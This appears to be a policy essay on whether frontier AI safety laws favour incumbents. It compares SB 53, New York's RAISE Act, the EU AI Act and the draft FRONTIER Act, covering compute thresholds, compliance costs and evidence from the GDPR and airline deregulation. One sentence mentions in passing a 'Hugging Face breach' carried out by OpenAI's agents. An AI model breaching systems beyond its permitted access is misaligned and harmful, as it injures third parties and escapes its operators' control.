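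The plaintiffs face a difficult case, because executives who publicly support the same idea have not necessarily made an agreement. American courts also generally protect companies that jointly ask the government for a rule, even one that would hurt competitors. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) notes that the plaintiffs do not object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, and this protection may explain why. If a court did find an agreement, good intentions would be a weak defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's claim that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe work.

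Amodei had anticipated the problem and asked the government to mediate the discussions, or at least to grant a "narrow waiver" for certain conversations about safety. Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or a law before starting work. Both men could be right, because OpenAI can let in outside evaluators without an agreement with Anthropic, but two companies cannot set a common limit on the speed of their progress without an agreement or a law.

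David Sacks accused the companies of wanting to "form a cartel". He also denied that METR, a non-profit that Amodei had named as a possible evaluator, was independent of Anthropic's investors and staff. The columnist Erick Erickson developed the charge in The Alpena News' *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026), arguing that Amodei had proposed audits but left out liability. Audits are a fixed cost that large companies absorb easily, he argued, while liability grows with a company's products and would cost Anthropic more. That was a fair criticism of the September essay, but in November Amodei asked for companies to remain liable for their carelessness.

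Erickson also pointed out that two of Anthropic's investors, Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, fund much of the safety movement. Both men began paying for work on AI risk years before Anthropic existed, so their investment in it can't have been their original motive. But it gives them a financial interest now, so a regulator that relied on groups they fund would also need advisers they don't fund.

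Some cooperation may not need an exemption, because the Justice Department can already tell companies in advance whether it would challenge a plan. It could probably approve the sharing of incident reports easily, but a joint limit on the pace of new models would be much closer to what antitrust law exists to prevent. If Congress set the limit instead, companies would not need an exemption because they would be obeying a law.

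An agreed slowdown is the safety proposal from which the leading companies could most obviously profit, and their customers would be worse off, as the plaintiffs say. But it would do little to keep new companies out unless the agreement covered them too.

### How the claim fits each company

**Meta** has mostly tried to avoid regulation. It opposed SB 1047, refused to sign the European code and lobbied for the block on state laws. In 2025 it set up its own super PACs for state elections. The safety commitments that Zuckerberg helped to design, in the White House accord, were voluntary. Meta has published more open-weight models than its main American rivals, which gave it a commercial reason, shared by many start-ups, to resist strict rules.

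**Google** has followed a similar course with less publicity. It came closest to pushing costs onto smaller firms when it asked the EU to regulate the users of general-purpose models.

**OpenAI** came closest to the traditional theory when Altman proposed licences in 2023, but it spent the next two years opposing or trying to soften binding rules. Its statements became more favourable to regulation in 2026, but it still took the opposite side from Anthropic in Massachusetts. The evidence supports the claim that all three companies tried to shape rules for their own benefit by keeping them weak, but there is little evidence that they wanted strict rules to keep start-ups out.

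Andreessen's firm, a16z, invests in many new AI companies and does not develop frontier models itself, so its opposition to safety rules fits its interests as well as its stated beliefs. It also owns a stake in OpenAI. A weak national law could help both OpenAI and the newer companies.

**Anthropic** is the hardest to classify. It has supported more binding rules than its rivals and spent heavily to do so. It already employs large safety teams, so it could gain if those rules forced xAI or Meta to hire their own, and the positions in the table don't rule out that motive. Some of Amodei's critics also suspect that he wants to suppress the open-weight models that compete with Anthropic's, 凤凰网 reported. That charge is weaker than the suspicion that Anthropic wants to burden its large rivals, because the laws it has backed cover large developers and do not ban open-weight models. Its draft federal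 bill, however, resembles what Meta or Google might have wanted.

Before Amodei's December post, Bullock wrote that Anthropic's leaders had always been good at saying sensible things about safety laws, but that people now had to judge the company by its actions. Amodei promised to lobby in person over the following months for strong state and federal rules. Anthropic's draft would not require evaluators to have a licence, and would not let the government block a model without going to court. Congress will probably have to decide both issues.

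## Whom AI safety laws cover and what they cost

Whether AI laws burden small companies depends mostly on the law. California's and New York's frontier AI laws put their heaviest duties on a few very large companies. The European Union's AI Act covers many more. Under the Act, a ten-person start-up that sells software for screening job applicants will have to meet most of the same requirements as a multinational selling the same thing.

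### The main laws side by side

The table compares the two state laws, the two relevant parts of the AI Act, and the FRONTIER Act, the main federal bill on frontier AI. Most of them use compute thresholds, and the usual American threshold is 10²⁶ operations in training.

| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York), as amended | EU AI Act, general-purpose models | EU AI Act, high-risk uses | FRONTIER Act (bill) |
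|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | December 2027 or August 2028 | Not yet law |
| Compute threshold | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ | About 10²³ for basic duties, 10²⁵ for safety duties | None | 10²⁶ |
| Size threshold for heavier duties | $500 million in annual revenue | $500 million in annual revenue | None | None | Two tiers, based on revenue and AI spending |
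| Highest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | €15 million or 3% of world turnover, whichever is higher | The same, but whichever is lower for small firms | $1 million per violation per day, or $10 million for defying an emergency order |
| Relief for small firms | Fewer duties, no fines under the act | Fewer duties | Simpler ways to comply | Simpler paperwork, priority in official test schemes | Fewer duties |
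| Open-weight models | No exemption | No exemption | Exempt from some documentation below 10²⁵ | No exemption | No exemption |

SB 53 requires every frontier developer to publish a transparency report with each new frontier model, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains. The report covers matters such as the model's intended uses and restrictions on those uses. Developers must report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days. Companies above the revenue threshold must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

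New York's amended RAISE Act, which Governor Hochul signed on 27 March 2026, "closely tracks" California's SB 53 in many respects, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* says legislators cut the maximum fines from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million. New York still gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident.

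The EU requires every provider of a general-purpose model to document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If training the model took more than 10²⁵ operations, the EU presumes that it poses "systemic risk", and the provider must also test the model, reduce its risks, secure it and report serious incidents. Separate high-risk rules apply to AI used in areas such as hiring, credit and education, however much computation it used. They require risk management, good data, record-keeping and human oversight. The high-risk rules were due to start in August 2026, but that year the EU postponed them to December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices. It also extended some of the relief for small firms to somewhat larger ones.

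The FRONTIER Act adds duties in three steps. U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) measures a company's size over the previous 36 months and counts its affiliates:

- **Any frontier developer** publishes a transparency report with each new frontier model and reports critical safety incidents within 72 hours.
- **A large one**, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending, also publishes a risk framework, registers with the Commerce Department, pays a fee and hires an outside auditor every year.
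- **A very large one**, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending, also hires a licensed organisation that assesses its safety work at least every six months.

A large developer's auditor checks whether the company has followed its own framework. The licensed organisation must judge whether the framework is good enough, which is harder. The bill's test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. As in the break-even calculation for delay, nobody can measure these probabilities well.

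The Commerce Secretary could also suspend a frontier model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90, with renewals if the danger continued. Willful violations could lead to ten years in prison.

LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the bill went to two House committees in July. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both houses pass it first. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reports that in September senators were working on a separate draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models. The next Congress may take up either text or write its own.

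### Which companies cross the thresholds?

A rough calculation converts these amounts of computation into dollars. Nvidia's H100 chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a well-run training job might achieve 40% of that. At that rate, training a model with 10²⁶ operations would take about 69 million chip-hours, or about $140 million at $2 an hour. On the same assumptions, training at the EU's threshold for systemic risk would cost about $14 million, and at its guideline for a general-purpose model only about $140,000, though newer chips lower all three costs.

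A company can hardly cross the American threshold by accident, because a training run that large costs some $140 million. OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Anthropic are the most likely members of the upper tier in California and New York, but outsiders can't be certain because developers usually keep their training computation secret. Microsoft and Amazon easily meet the revenue test, but whether they count depends on how they trained their own models. The lower tier may be nearly empty, since only a few well-funded start-ups could spend that much on a training run while earning less than $500 million a year.

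The federal bill's top tier would probably cover the same leading companies. The June draft that preceded it would have required audits twice a year at OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Meta also earns and spends far more than the July bill's minimums. A company must meet both the revenue and the spending test, so a laboratory with investors but no customers would stay in the lowest tier. Safe Superintelligence, a start-up founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist, had raised about $3 billion by 2025 without selling anything. The revenue test favours entrants like this one, but revenue is a poor measure of danger, because the company could spend all of that money on a dangerous model and still have to file only a transparency report and incident reports.

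More companies meet the European thresholds. By June 2025, Epoch AI, a research group that estimates training computation, had counted over 30 models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, from 12 developers including Mistral. By August 2025, 26 companies had signed all of the EU's voluntary code for general-purpose models, including small European firms such as Pleias and Aleph Alpha. Most of these small signatories are far from the frontier and must provide documentation and copyright policies, but not tests for catastrophic risk.

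### Capable models below the threshold

A December 2026 disclosure by Anthropic weakens the case for the American threshold of 10²⁶ operations. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, wrote that most Claude models released that year had used fewer operations than that, including some that advanced the frontier (Kaplan, 2026). "In many cases they used considerably less," he added, as quoted in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong (backslashN, 2026). The post also reports Anthropic's clarification that its count includes reinforcement learning and other training after the first stage, so the company did not get below the threshold by leaving that work out.

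Kaplan's statement means that Anthropic's largest models could still exceed the threshold, and a company needs only one such model to be a frontier developer. But California's SB 53 requires transparency reports and risk frameworks only for frontier models, so it would not have required either for most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026. Anthropic publishes safety reports anyway, but a less careful company with equally efficient methods might not.

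An efficient developer can stay far below the American computing threshold. DeepSeek's V3, the basis of the Chinese model that alarmed American investors in early 2025, used 37 billion parameters for each of its 14.8 trillion training tokens (fragments of text). At the usual six operations per parameter per token, that makes about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a thirtieth of the American threshold and a third of the European one. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) warned of the opposite problem, "scope creep", in which investment and faster computers push more developers over the American threshold.

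IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Anthropic regarded a training-compute threshold of 10²⁶ FLOPs as a starting point when it supported SB 53, and that it has recommended 10²⁵ since June. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, thought the lower threshold might affect Anthropic more than most developers, because he believed Anthropic trained its models more efficiently. He also said that relying on 10²⁶ alone had left the Hugging Face breach outside regulation. That claim is hard to check, because OpenAI's agents carried out the breach and Anthropic does not know other developers' training data.

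A regulator can correct a threshold only if the law allows it. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) notes that a California state department recommends changes to the definitions every year, and the legislature can act on them. The European Commission can designate a model as a systemic risk even if it falls below the 10²⁵ compute threshold. The FRONTIER Act would let officials raise its compute threshold but never lower it. This restriction is evidently meant to keep the law from gradually covering small companies, but it leaves officials no way to reach a capable model that falls below the threshold.

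The bill's preemption clause would widen that gap. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan explains that the clause would bar states from imposing new duties on AI developers concerning outside audits, incident reports and the disclosure of catastrophic risks. The clause protects developers of any AI model, not only those that the federal duties cover. A model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations could therefore be too small for the federal duties and also exempt from new state ones.

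Other measures also have defects. In November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Loss reflects gains from better methods as well as from more computation. But Kaplan points out that it does not depend on reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learn to write code and solve science problems, so a company could make a model much better at hacking without changing its loss. Testing for dangerous abilities is more direct, but someone must test a model before knowing whether the law covers it. A threshold based on total AI spending would cover a leading company even if it trained its models efficiently, and would exempt most start-ups. The FRONTIER Act uses spending, but only for companies that have already trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations.

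### What compliance costs

The best-known official estimate for the EU's high-risk rules comes from the European Commission's 2021 impact assessment. The Commission estimated that meeting the requirements would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for a typical high-risk system worth about €170,000, and that checking compliance would add €3,000 to €7,500. It relied on a study it had ordered from researchers led by the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels think tank. The researchers broke each requirement into tasks, estimated how long the tasks would take and multiplied the hours by wages.

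The same researchers found that a company starting from nothing would pay much more to meet the requirements, about 17% of the system's price, or €29,000. A company without a quality management system (documented procedures for designing and checking its products) would also need €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up and about €71,000 a year to maintain it. For a start-up with €1 million in annual revenue, the set-up alone would cost 19% to 33% of a year's sales. A medical device maker probably has such a system already. Costs therefore differ greatly between established firms in regulated industries and new software companies, which the average does not show.

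The Center for Data Innovation, a critic of the law and part of a think tank that receives money from technology companies, used some of the same numbers to reach a far larger figure. In 2021 it estimated that the AI Act would cost Europe's economy €31 billion over five years. It also calculated that a business with €10 million in turnover could pay up to €400,000 to deploy one high-risk system and lose 40% of its profit. The CEPS researchers replied that the Center had applied their 17% to all AI investment, as though every system were high-risk and no company already did any of the work. The Commission expected only 5% to 15% of systems to be high-risk. Adjusting for that alone would reduce the €31 billion to between €1.6 billion and €4.7 billion. The objection is weaker against the estimate for a single small business, which already assumes that the business has a high-risk system.

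All these estimates predate the final law, the technical standards and the spread of chatbots. Nobody can compare these forecasts with actual compliance costs until the high-risk duties apply.

There is even less evidence on the cost of the American frontier laws. California's fiscal analysis of SB 53 covered the law's cost to the state. Leading developers published safety frameworks and model reports before any law required them, so their extra cost is probably small, although these documents become more expensive once lawyers must defend everything in them.

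Suppose compliance takes ten full-time staff at $400,000 each and $6 million in outside audits, for a total of $10 million a year. The table shows how much that cost would matter to the smallest company that could fall into each tier, with the FRONTIER Act's three-year minimums spread evenly across the years.

| Smallest company in the tier | Yearly revenue | Yearly AI spending | $10 million as a share of revenue | As a share of AI spending |
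|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and RAISE Act, upper tier | $500 million | No minimum | 2% | — |
| FRONTIER Act, large | $17 million | $333 million | 60% | 3% |
| FRONTIER Act, very large | $1.7 billion | $3.3 billion | 0.6% | 0.3% |

The middle row covers the entrants that would feel the law's cost. A young company with little revenue would pay the $10 million out of its investors' money. This would raise its AI spending by 3%, which would be unwelcome but is unlikely to decide whether it survives. The sum is deliberately high for this tier, which needs an annual audit but no licensed assessor. Penalties are a greater worry. The FRONTIER Act's cap of $1 million per violation per day is the same for a start-up as for Google, so a report published 30 days late could in principle cost either company $30 million. The European cap for general-purpose models is 3% of revenue, so it grows with the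 company. For Alphabet, Google's parent, which had revenue of about $400 billion in 2025, the cap would be about $12 billion.

### Have the laws changed what start-ups do?

No study from 2025 or 2026 convincingly shows how AI safety laws have affected start-up funding, company formation or product launches. Most of the laws are too new. SB 53 has applied for less than a year, the RAISE Act has not taken effect, and the European rules most likely to hurt small firms are at least a year away.

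More years of data will not solve every problem in measuring what these laws cost. The frontier laws bind so few companies that one firm's bad year could change the average, and those companies sell the same models almost everywhere, which leaves no unregulated group for comparison. Investment in AI has also grown so fast that a moderate loss would be hard to detect. A fall in European funding relative to American funding would be weak evidence of harm from the AI Act, because Europe had less venture capital long before the Act existed.

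In late 2022 the appliedAI Initiative, a German organisation that promotes the use of AI, asked 113 European AI start-ups about the draft act. About a third thought their systems would count as high-risk, more than twice the Commission's highest estimate. Another 16% were considering leaving Europe or giving up AI, though the survey could not measure how many later left. Of 15 venture capital firms, 11 expected the act to make European AI start-ups less competitive. These answers show anxiety about the act, but the respondents chose to take part, had an interest in a lighter law, and were predicting the effect of a text that later changed.

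A second appliedAI study, in 2023, may be more informative because it covered products. Of 106 business uses of AI, the researchers classed 18% as high-risk and 42% as low-risk, and could not classify the other 40%. A large company can ask its lawyers about an unclear case, but a founder may choose a different product instead, as advocates of the opportunity framing fear. Clearer definitions would make that less likely without removing any protection.

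The EU's postponement offers economists a better test. It gave start-ups in hiring, credit and education more time to comply with the high-risk rules, but changed little for those in areas such as video games. If the rules were holding companies back, funding and product launches should have risen in the affected fields relative to the others after the EU announced the delay. Researchers have used similar comparisons to study European privacy law. The result would still be slightly unclear, because investors knew that the duties would eventually apply.

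### Costs for companies outside the thresholds

New York's law does not count companies as frontier developers if they only use, host or build applications on others' models (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). A frontier developer may pass some of its compliance costs on to these companies, but $10 million spread across a leading developer's customers would barely raise prices.

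If the Commerce Secretary suspended a model under the FRONTIER Act, a start-up whose only product relied on that model could lose access overnight, even though it had not created the danger. A prudent start-up would keep a second supplier ready, which takes engineering time. But start-ups already risk losing access without the law, because a developer can withdraw a model whenever it likes.

It is unclear whether SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act cover companies that modify an open-weight model. Both count the computing operations used in the original training run together with those used in any later fine-tuning that a developer "applies to a preceding foundation model". On a broad reading, a start-up that spent $5,000 fine-tuning an open-weight model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations would have trained a frontier model. It would then have to file a transparency report and incident reports. Under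 the federal bill, it could also face the same daily fines as the model's creator. A court might well reject that reading, but settling the question could take a lawsuit that a start-up would not want to pay for.

Under the European Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a general-purpose model normally becomes a provider only by using more than a third of the computation used to train the original. Congress could adopt the same rule in one sentence of legislation. For a model trained with 10²⁵ operations, reaching the threshold would cost about $4.6 million at the prices given earlier, far more than most start-ups spend on fine-tuning.

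None of the American laws bans open-weight models. Under the FRONTIER Act, releasing a model's weights may call for a new risk assessment, and the cybersecurity duty covers only weights that are not public. The Act would be less effective after release. An emergency order extends to modified versions of a model, but it binds only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act together with them. An independent company that had downloaded the model could probably keep running it, which would help its business but make a dangerous model harder to contain.

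The EU's high-risk rules give application companies the least protection. A start-up that turns a large developer's model into a recruitment tool becomes the provider of a high-risk system and carries the duties itself, even though it depends on the developer for some of the information it needs about the model. The act requires general-purpose developers to supply documentation to companies that build on their models, but it exempts publishers of open-weight models trained with less than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. This exemption reduces the work for small publishers but may increase it for small companies that build on their models.

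Companies close to a threshold have less reason to worry under the American laws than under a rule that begins abruptly. SB 53 and the RAISE Act already require transparency reports from companies below $500 million in revenue. The additional framework required above that threshold would cost a company of that size perhaps 1% or 2% of revenue, so no sensible company would turn away customers to avoid it. The FRONTIER Act gives a company that grows into a new tier at least 90 days to comply, which is short for a firm that has never had an auditor.

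State laws on catastrophic AI risk are so far fairly similar and apply to only a few wealthy developers, although supporters of preemption often describe start-ups struggling with 50 different state laws. New York dropped its own test of $100 million in training costs to match California, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. A developer that reports every incident within New York's 72-hour deadline will also meet California's usual deadline.

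State laws differ more on hiring software, chatbots for children, privacy and consumer protection, and these are the laws that start-ups are likely to encounter. The FRONTIER Act would let states keep regulating companies that use or deploy AI, and would preserve state laws protecting minors. It would therefore simplify the rules mostly for the companies best able to handle complex ones, while a small firm selling recruitment software in 20 states would gain almost nothing.

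### The cost of training a leading model

A company that wants to compete with the leaders must spend much more than any of these costs. In 2024 researchers at Epoch AI and Stanford estimated that the chips and energy for training GPT-4 had cost about $40 million, with the price of the chips spread over their useful life. They found that the cost of the most expensive training runs had grown about 2.4-fold a year since 2016 and would pass $1 billion by 2027 if the trend continued. These figures exclude staff, who accounted for 29% to 49% of the total cost of developing the models the researchers studied in detail.

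The final training run is only part of the expense, because developers first try many ideas that fail. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, most of it on experiments and models that it never released. The assumed $10 million compliance cost is 0.2% of that. Even if the true cost were ten times larger, it would be 2%.

If, as Kaplan's figure suggests, Anthropic can reach the frontier with under 10²⁶ operations, the final training run for such a model might cost less than $140 million, which several start-ups could raise. But Anthropic needed researchers, experiments and earlier models to learn how to train so efficiently, and a newcomer cannot rent that knowledge the way it rents computing power. Methods do spread as staff change jobs and publish papers. If they spread quickly, entrants will spend less on computing and compliance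 will make up a larger share of their costs, although their models may then use too little computing power to be covered by a law with a fixed compute threshold.

The comparison leaves out any delay from licensing, but the two state laws, the FRONTIER Act and the EU's rules for general-purpose models do not require developers to get official approval before releasing a model. A start-up selling a high-risk application in Europe never intended to train a leading model, so it will compare the cost of a quality system, €193,000 or more, with its own sales rather than with the cost of training such a model.

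SB 53 also makes a small attempt to lower the larger barrier, the cost of computing power. It set up a group to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster that would give researchers and start-ups cheaper access to chips. The legislature left funding for the cluster itself to a later budget.

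## What regulation did to competition in other industries

AI laws are too new for much evidence about how they affect competition, but economists have measured how other rules affected small firms and new entrants. The closest comparison is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, because it also covers a fast-moving digital industry led by a few very large companies.

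### Europe's privacy law and the suppliers behind websites

The EU passed the GDPR in April 2016 and began enforcing it on 25 May 2018. Anyone who handles EU residents' personal data, in any country, must have a legal basis such as consent, use no more data than necessary and keep it secure. Regulators can fine a company up to 4% of its worldwide annual revenue or €20 million, whichever is higher, so a company with €10 million in annual revenue could be fined up to twice that amount.

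Many supporters of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) hoped it would restrain Google and Facebook, which earn most of their money from advertising based on personal data. At first it seems to have increased their share of the market for the outside services that most websites use to sell advertising, count visitors or host videos. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, recorded which suppliers of these services a browser contacted when it opened each of more than 27,000 popular sites. They scanned the sites just before the GDPR's May 2018 deadline and repeatedly until December 2018, through a connection that made the browser appear to be in France. Within a week of the deadline, the average site had cut its suppliers by about 15%, from 14.5 to 12.4, and its advertising suppliers by 24%.

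The researchers measured concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of firms' percentage market shares. Ten equal firms score 1,000 and a monopoly scores 10,000. They defined a supplier's market share as its share of all links between websites and suppliers. The index rose 17%, from 146 to 171. That is still very low, partly because the figure combines different services. In audience measurement alone, the index rose from 4,116 to 4,355. American regulators at the time considered any market above 2,500 highly concentrated.

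A large firm can lose business and still gain share if other suppliers lose proportionally more. Suppose a website uses Google and nine small suppliers, then drops two of the small ones to reduce its legal risk. Google's share of the site's suppliers rises from 10% to 12.5%, although Google has gained no customers. Sites did roughly this. When a site used both Google's advertising platform and a competitor, then dropped one, it kept Google 98.9% of the time. Facebook's reach fell from 49.8% of the sites to 45%, but other suppliers lost proportionally more, so its share of all links rose slightly. Among the suppliers that neither company owned, concentration fell by 6%.

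The websites' own choices probably raised concentration more than users' consent decisions did. One theory had been that people would consent more readily to famous companies, but concentration rose by a similar amount whether or not a site used a standard tool for requesting consent. Johnson and colleagues suggest that large suppliers may have offered a better product or better compliance. A site that uses a well-known supplier may also hope that regulators will pursue the supplier first.

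By the end of 2018, overall concentration had returned to its earlier level. Of the four largest kinds of supplier, only advertising was still more concentrated than before the deadline, by 6.3%. Weak enforcement may partly explain the reversal, because regulators did not fine anyone in this industry until late 2020. When enforcement looked more likely, in 2020 and 2021, sites cut suppliers and concentration rose again.

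The study's main weakness is that it has no control group, because the GDPR covers foreign sites with European visitors and some sites changed their practices for everyone. The researchers also had only one scan from before the deadline. It is hard to think of a reason other than the GDPR for so many sites to drop suppliers in the same few days, but the end-of-year figures could reflect many other changes.

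The GDPR's effect on privacy was not obviously large either. *Before and after GDPR* (Kollnig, Binns and colleagues, 2021) studied nearly two million Android apps and found limited change in how many let other companies track users. The same few large companies still controlled most of the tracking.

### The missing apps

The most alarming estimate of the GDPR's effect on small developers comes from *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022), which followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared around the time the law took effect, and the number of new apps per quarter then fell by 47%.

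The apps that disappeared accounted for only about 3% of usage, so few people would have missed them. The fall in new apps could matter much more, because developers can't tell in advance which apps will succeed. The number of new apps that reached 100,000 installations fell by 40%, nearly as much as the total number of new apps. The researchers used a model of the market to estimate that users would eventually lose about a third of the value they got from apps, not counting any benefit from better privacy.

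Janßen and colleagues had no control group either. In the year after the GDPR took effect, 42% of apps from EU developers disappeared, but so did 38% to 50% of apps from developers in six distant countries, including India, Japan and Israel. The researchers take this as a sign that the GDPR had effects worldwide, but something else could have caused the apps to disappear.

In *The Cost of the GDPR for Apps?*, Kollnig and Binns (2022) argue that the study by Janßen and colleagues mostly measured Google's removal of old and low-quality apps from its store, which happened at about the time the GDPR took effect. Apple's store, which had always removed outdated apps, lost only about a tenth of its apps in the following quarters. Janßen and colleagues had considered several of Google's policy changes and ruled them out because of their timing, but Kollnig and Binns say that Janßen and colleagues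 overlooked a minimum technical standard that Google announced in December 2017.

Google is a less likely cause of the fall in new apps, since Apple's store also had about half as many new apps by late 2018. But the decline began in 2017, perhaps because developers anticipated the law or because the market was maturing. Janßen and colleagues also surveyed 650 German developers. One in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements, and one in eleven had decided not to launch one. The survey missed developers who had already given up, so these numbers may be too low. The law very likely deprived users of some good apps, but it probably did not remove a third of them.

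### Venture investment after the GDPR

*The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation* (2021), by Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman, compared investment in technology ventures in the EU with investment in the United States and elsewhere between January 2014 and April 2019. After the regulation took effect, the number of monthly deals in the EU fell by 26% relative to the United States, according to INFORMS's *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021). The drop was 30% for ventures up to three years old and 31% for ventures that relied heavily on data. The effects were largest in the first six months.

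The comparison can exaggerate Europe's loss if investment moved from Europe to the United States. If each region starts with 100 deals and 13 move from Europe to the United States, Europe has 87 and the United States has 113. Europe is 23% behind the United States, although it lost only 13% of its deals. The study also ends less than a year after enforcement began, so it can't show whether investors returned once they understood the law.

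*How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jin, Leccese and colleagues, 2025) compares industries that depend heavily on data with industries that don't, in both Europe and the United States, before and after the GDPR. This is a stricter test because shocks to all European start-ups, or to all data companies, largely cancel out. In data-dependent European industries, funding rounds with American investors and no European ones fell by 19% relative to the comparison groups. That is good evidence that the law put off some foreign investors, though it covers only one kind of funding round.

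Compliance costs and uncertainty are both possible reasons. Regulators in different EU countries enforced the GDPR, and investors could not be sure what each would accept.

### Does the burden shrink as firms grow?

Critics of regulation usually claim that compliance in general, not just with the GDPR, burdens the smallest firms most. The National Association of Manufacturers (2023), an American lobby group, estimated that federal rules cost the United States $3.1 trillion in 2022, or 12% of its GDP, and that small businesses bore a disproportionate share.

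Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic (2023), in *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States*, reached a different result by looking at what employees do. They rated 19,636 work tasks by how closely each relates to regulation, then applied the ratings to government data on jobs and wages at about 1.2 million workplaces from 2002 to 2014. The average firm spent 1.3% to 3.3% of its wage bill on regulatory work, depending on how broadly they defined compliance.

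Firms with around 500 employees spent the largest share of their wage bill on compliance. Their share was 47% higher than that of the smallest firms and 18% higher than that of the largest. If the smallest firms spent 1% of their wages on compliance, firms with 500 employees would spend 1.47% and the largest about 1.25%. Trebbi and colleagues attribute the rise up to 500 employees to exemptions for small firms, and the fall beyond that size to the money large firms save by giving the work to specialists. They found no sign that regulators' enforcement explained the pattern.

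This is strong evidence against the idea that regulation always burdens the smallest firms most. It is weaker evidence about new entrants, because the researchers counted the running costs of existing firms. They left out the one-time cost of learning the rules and setting up systems, and could not observe companies that were never founded. They also left out payments to outside lawyers and accountants, on whom small firms probably depend more.

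*Regulatory Costs and Market Power* (Singla, 2023) found much more harm to small firms. Singla used machine learning to extract the costs that American agencies had predicted for major environmental, workplace and similar rules between 1970 and 2018. He compared small and large firms in the same industry, state and year. When regulatory costs doubled, employment fell by 1.5% at small firms and rose by 1.4% at large ones. Rules that agencies proposed but never adopted had no such effect on concentration, which makes it less likely that some other trend explains his results.

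Singla calculated that rising regulatory costs could explain 31% to 37% of the growth in large firms' market power. This estimate is much less certain than the comparison of firms within one industry, because he applied the average relationship in his data to several decades of change across the whole economy. His cost figures are also the agencies' forecasts rather than firms' actual spending.

Singla estimates that rules cost small firms an average of $9,093 per employee and large firms $5,246, which seems to contradict Trebbi and colleagues. Part of the explanation may be that Singla included machinery and other equipment that rules require, while Trebbi and colleagues mainly measured staff time. A small workshop that needs a $50,000 filter has few employees to spread the cost across, but it may not need a compliance officer. The audits and reports in frontier AI laws are closer to staff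 time than to equipment.

Singla also examined firms' comments on proposed rules and found that large firms opposed most regulation but supported rules that would hurt small firms. The leading AI developers' lobbying matches the general opposition more closely than the support for rules that would hurt small firms.

In a competitive economy, high profits should attract new firms. Germán Gutiérrez and Thomas Philippon tested this for American industries in *The Failure of Free Entry* (2019). They measured how attractive each industry was using Tobin's q, the market value of its companies relative to the value of their assets. Until the late 1990s, more firms entered industries with a high q, but after that the relationship disappeared. Gutiérrez and Philippon found that regulation and lobbying could explain the change, while changes in technology could not. After regulation increased, small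 firms grew more slowly than large ones, especially in industries that lobbied heavily.

Their measure of regulation counts restrictions in legal texts without distinguishing rules that keep competitors out from rules that let them in. Industries may also lobby more because they are already concentrated. Philippon himself writes in NBER's *The Economics and Politics of Market Concentration* that "we do not know for sure" whether American industries have become more concentrated since 2000 because companies were protecting their profits.

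### American airlines before 1978

The clearest case of regulation protecting incumbents is the US airline industry. From 1938 to 1978, the Civil Aeronautics Board and its predecessor decided which airlines could fly between states, on which routes and at what fares. An applicant had to show that "public convenience and necessity" required its service, and existing airlines could argue that it didn't. Between 1950 and 1974, the board approved none of the 79 applications it received from companies that wanted to start a scheduled domestic airline.

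The Civil Aeronautics Board had no power over flights within a single state, which gave economists a comparison group. In the mid-1970s, a Senate subcommittee under Edward Kennedy compared the 338-mile flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco, which cost $18.75, with the 399-mile flight from Boston to Washington, which cost $41.67. The California route was much busier and had better weather, so regulation can't account for the whole difference. But Southwest, which then flew only within Texas, also charged far less than airlines on similar routes between states.

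Congress began phasing out these controls in 1978. United supported the change, but most other large airlines had opposed it, as one would expect if the controls protected them. New airlines such as People Express entered, and Southwest later became one of the country's largest. The economists Steven Morrison and Clifford Winston estimated in the 1990s that fares were about 22% lower than they would have been under regulation. But many entrants failed, and four airlines now carry most domestic passengers.

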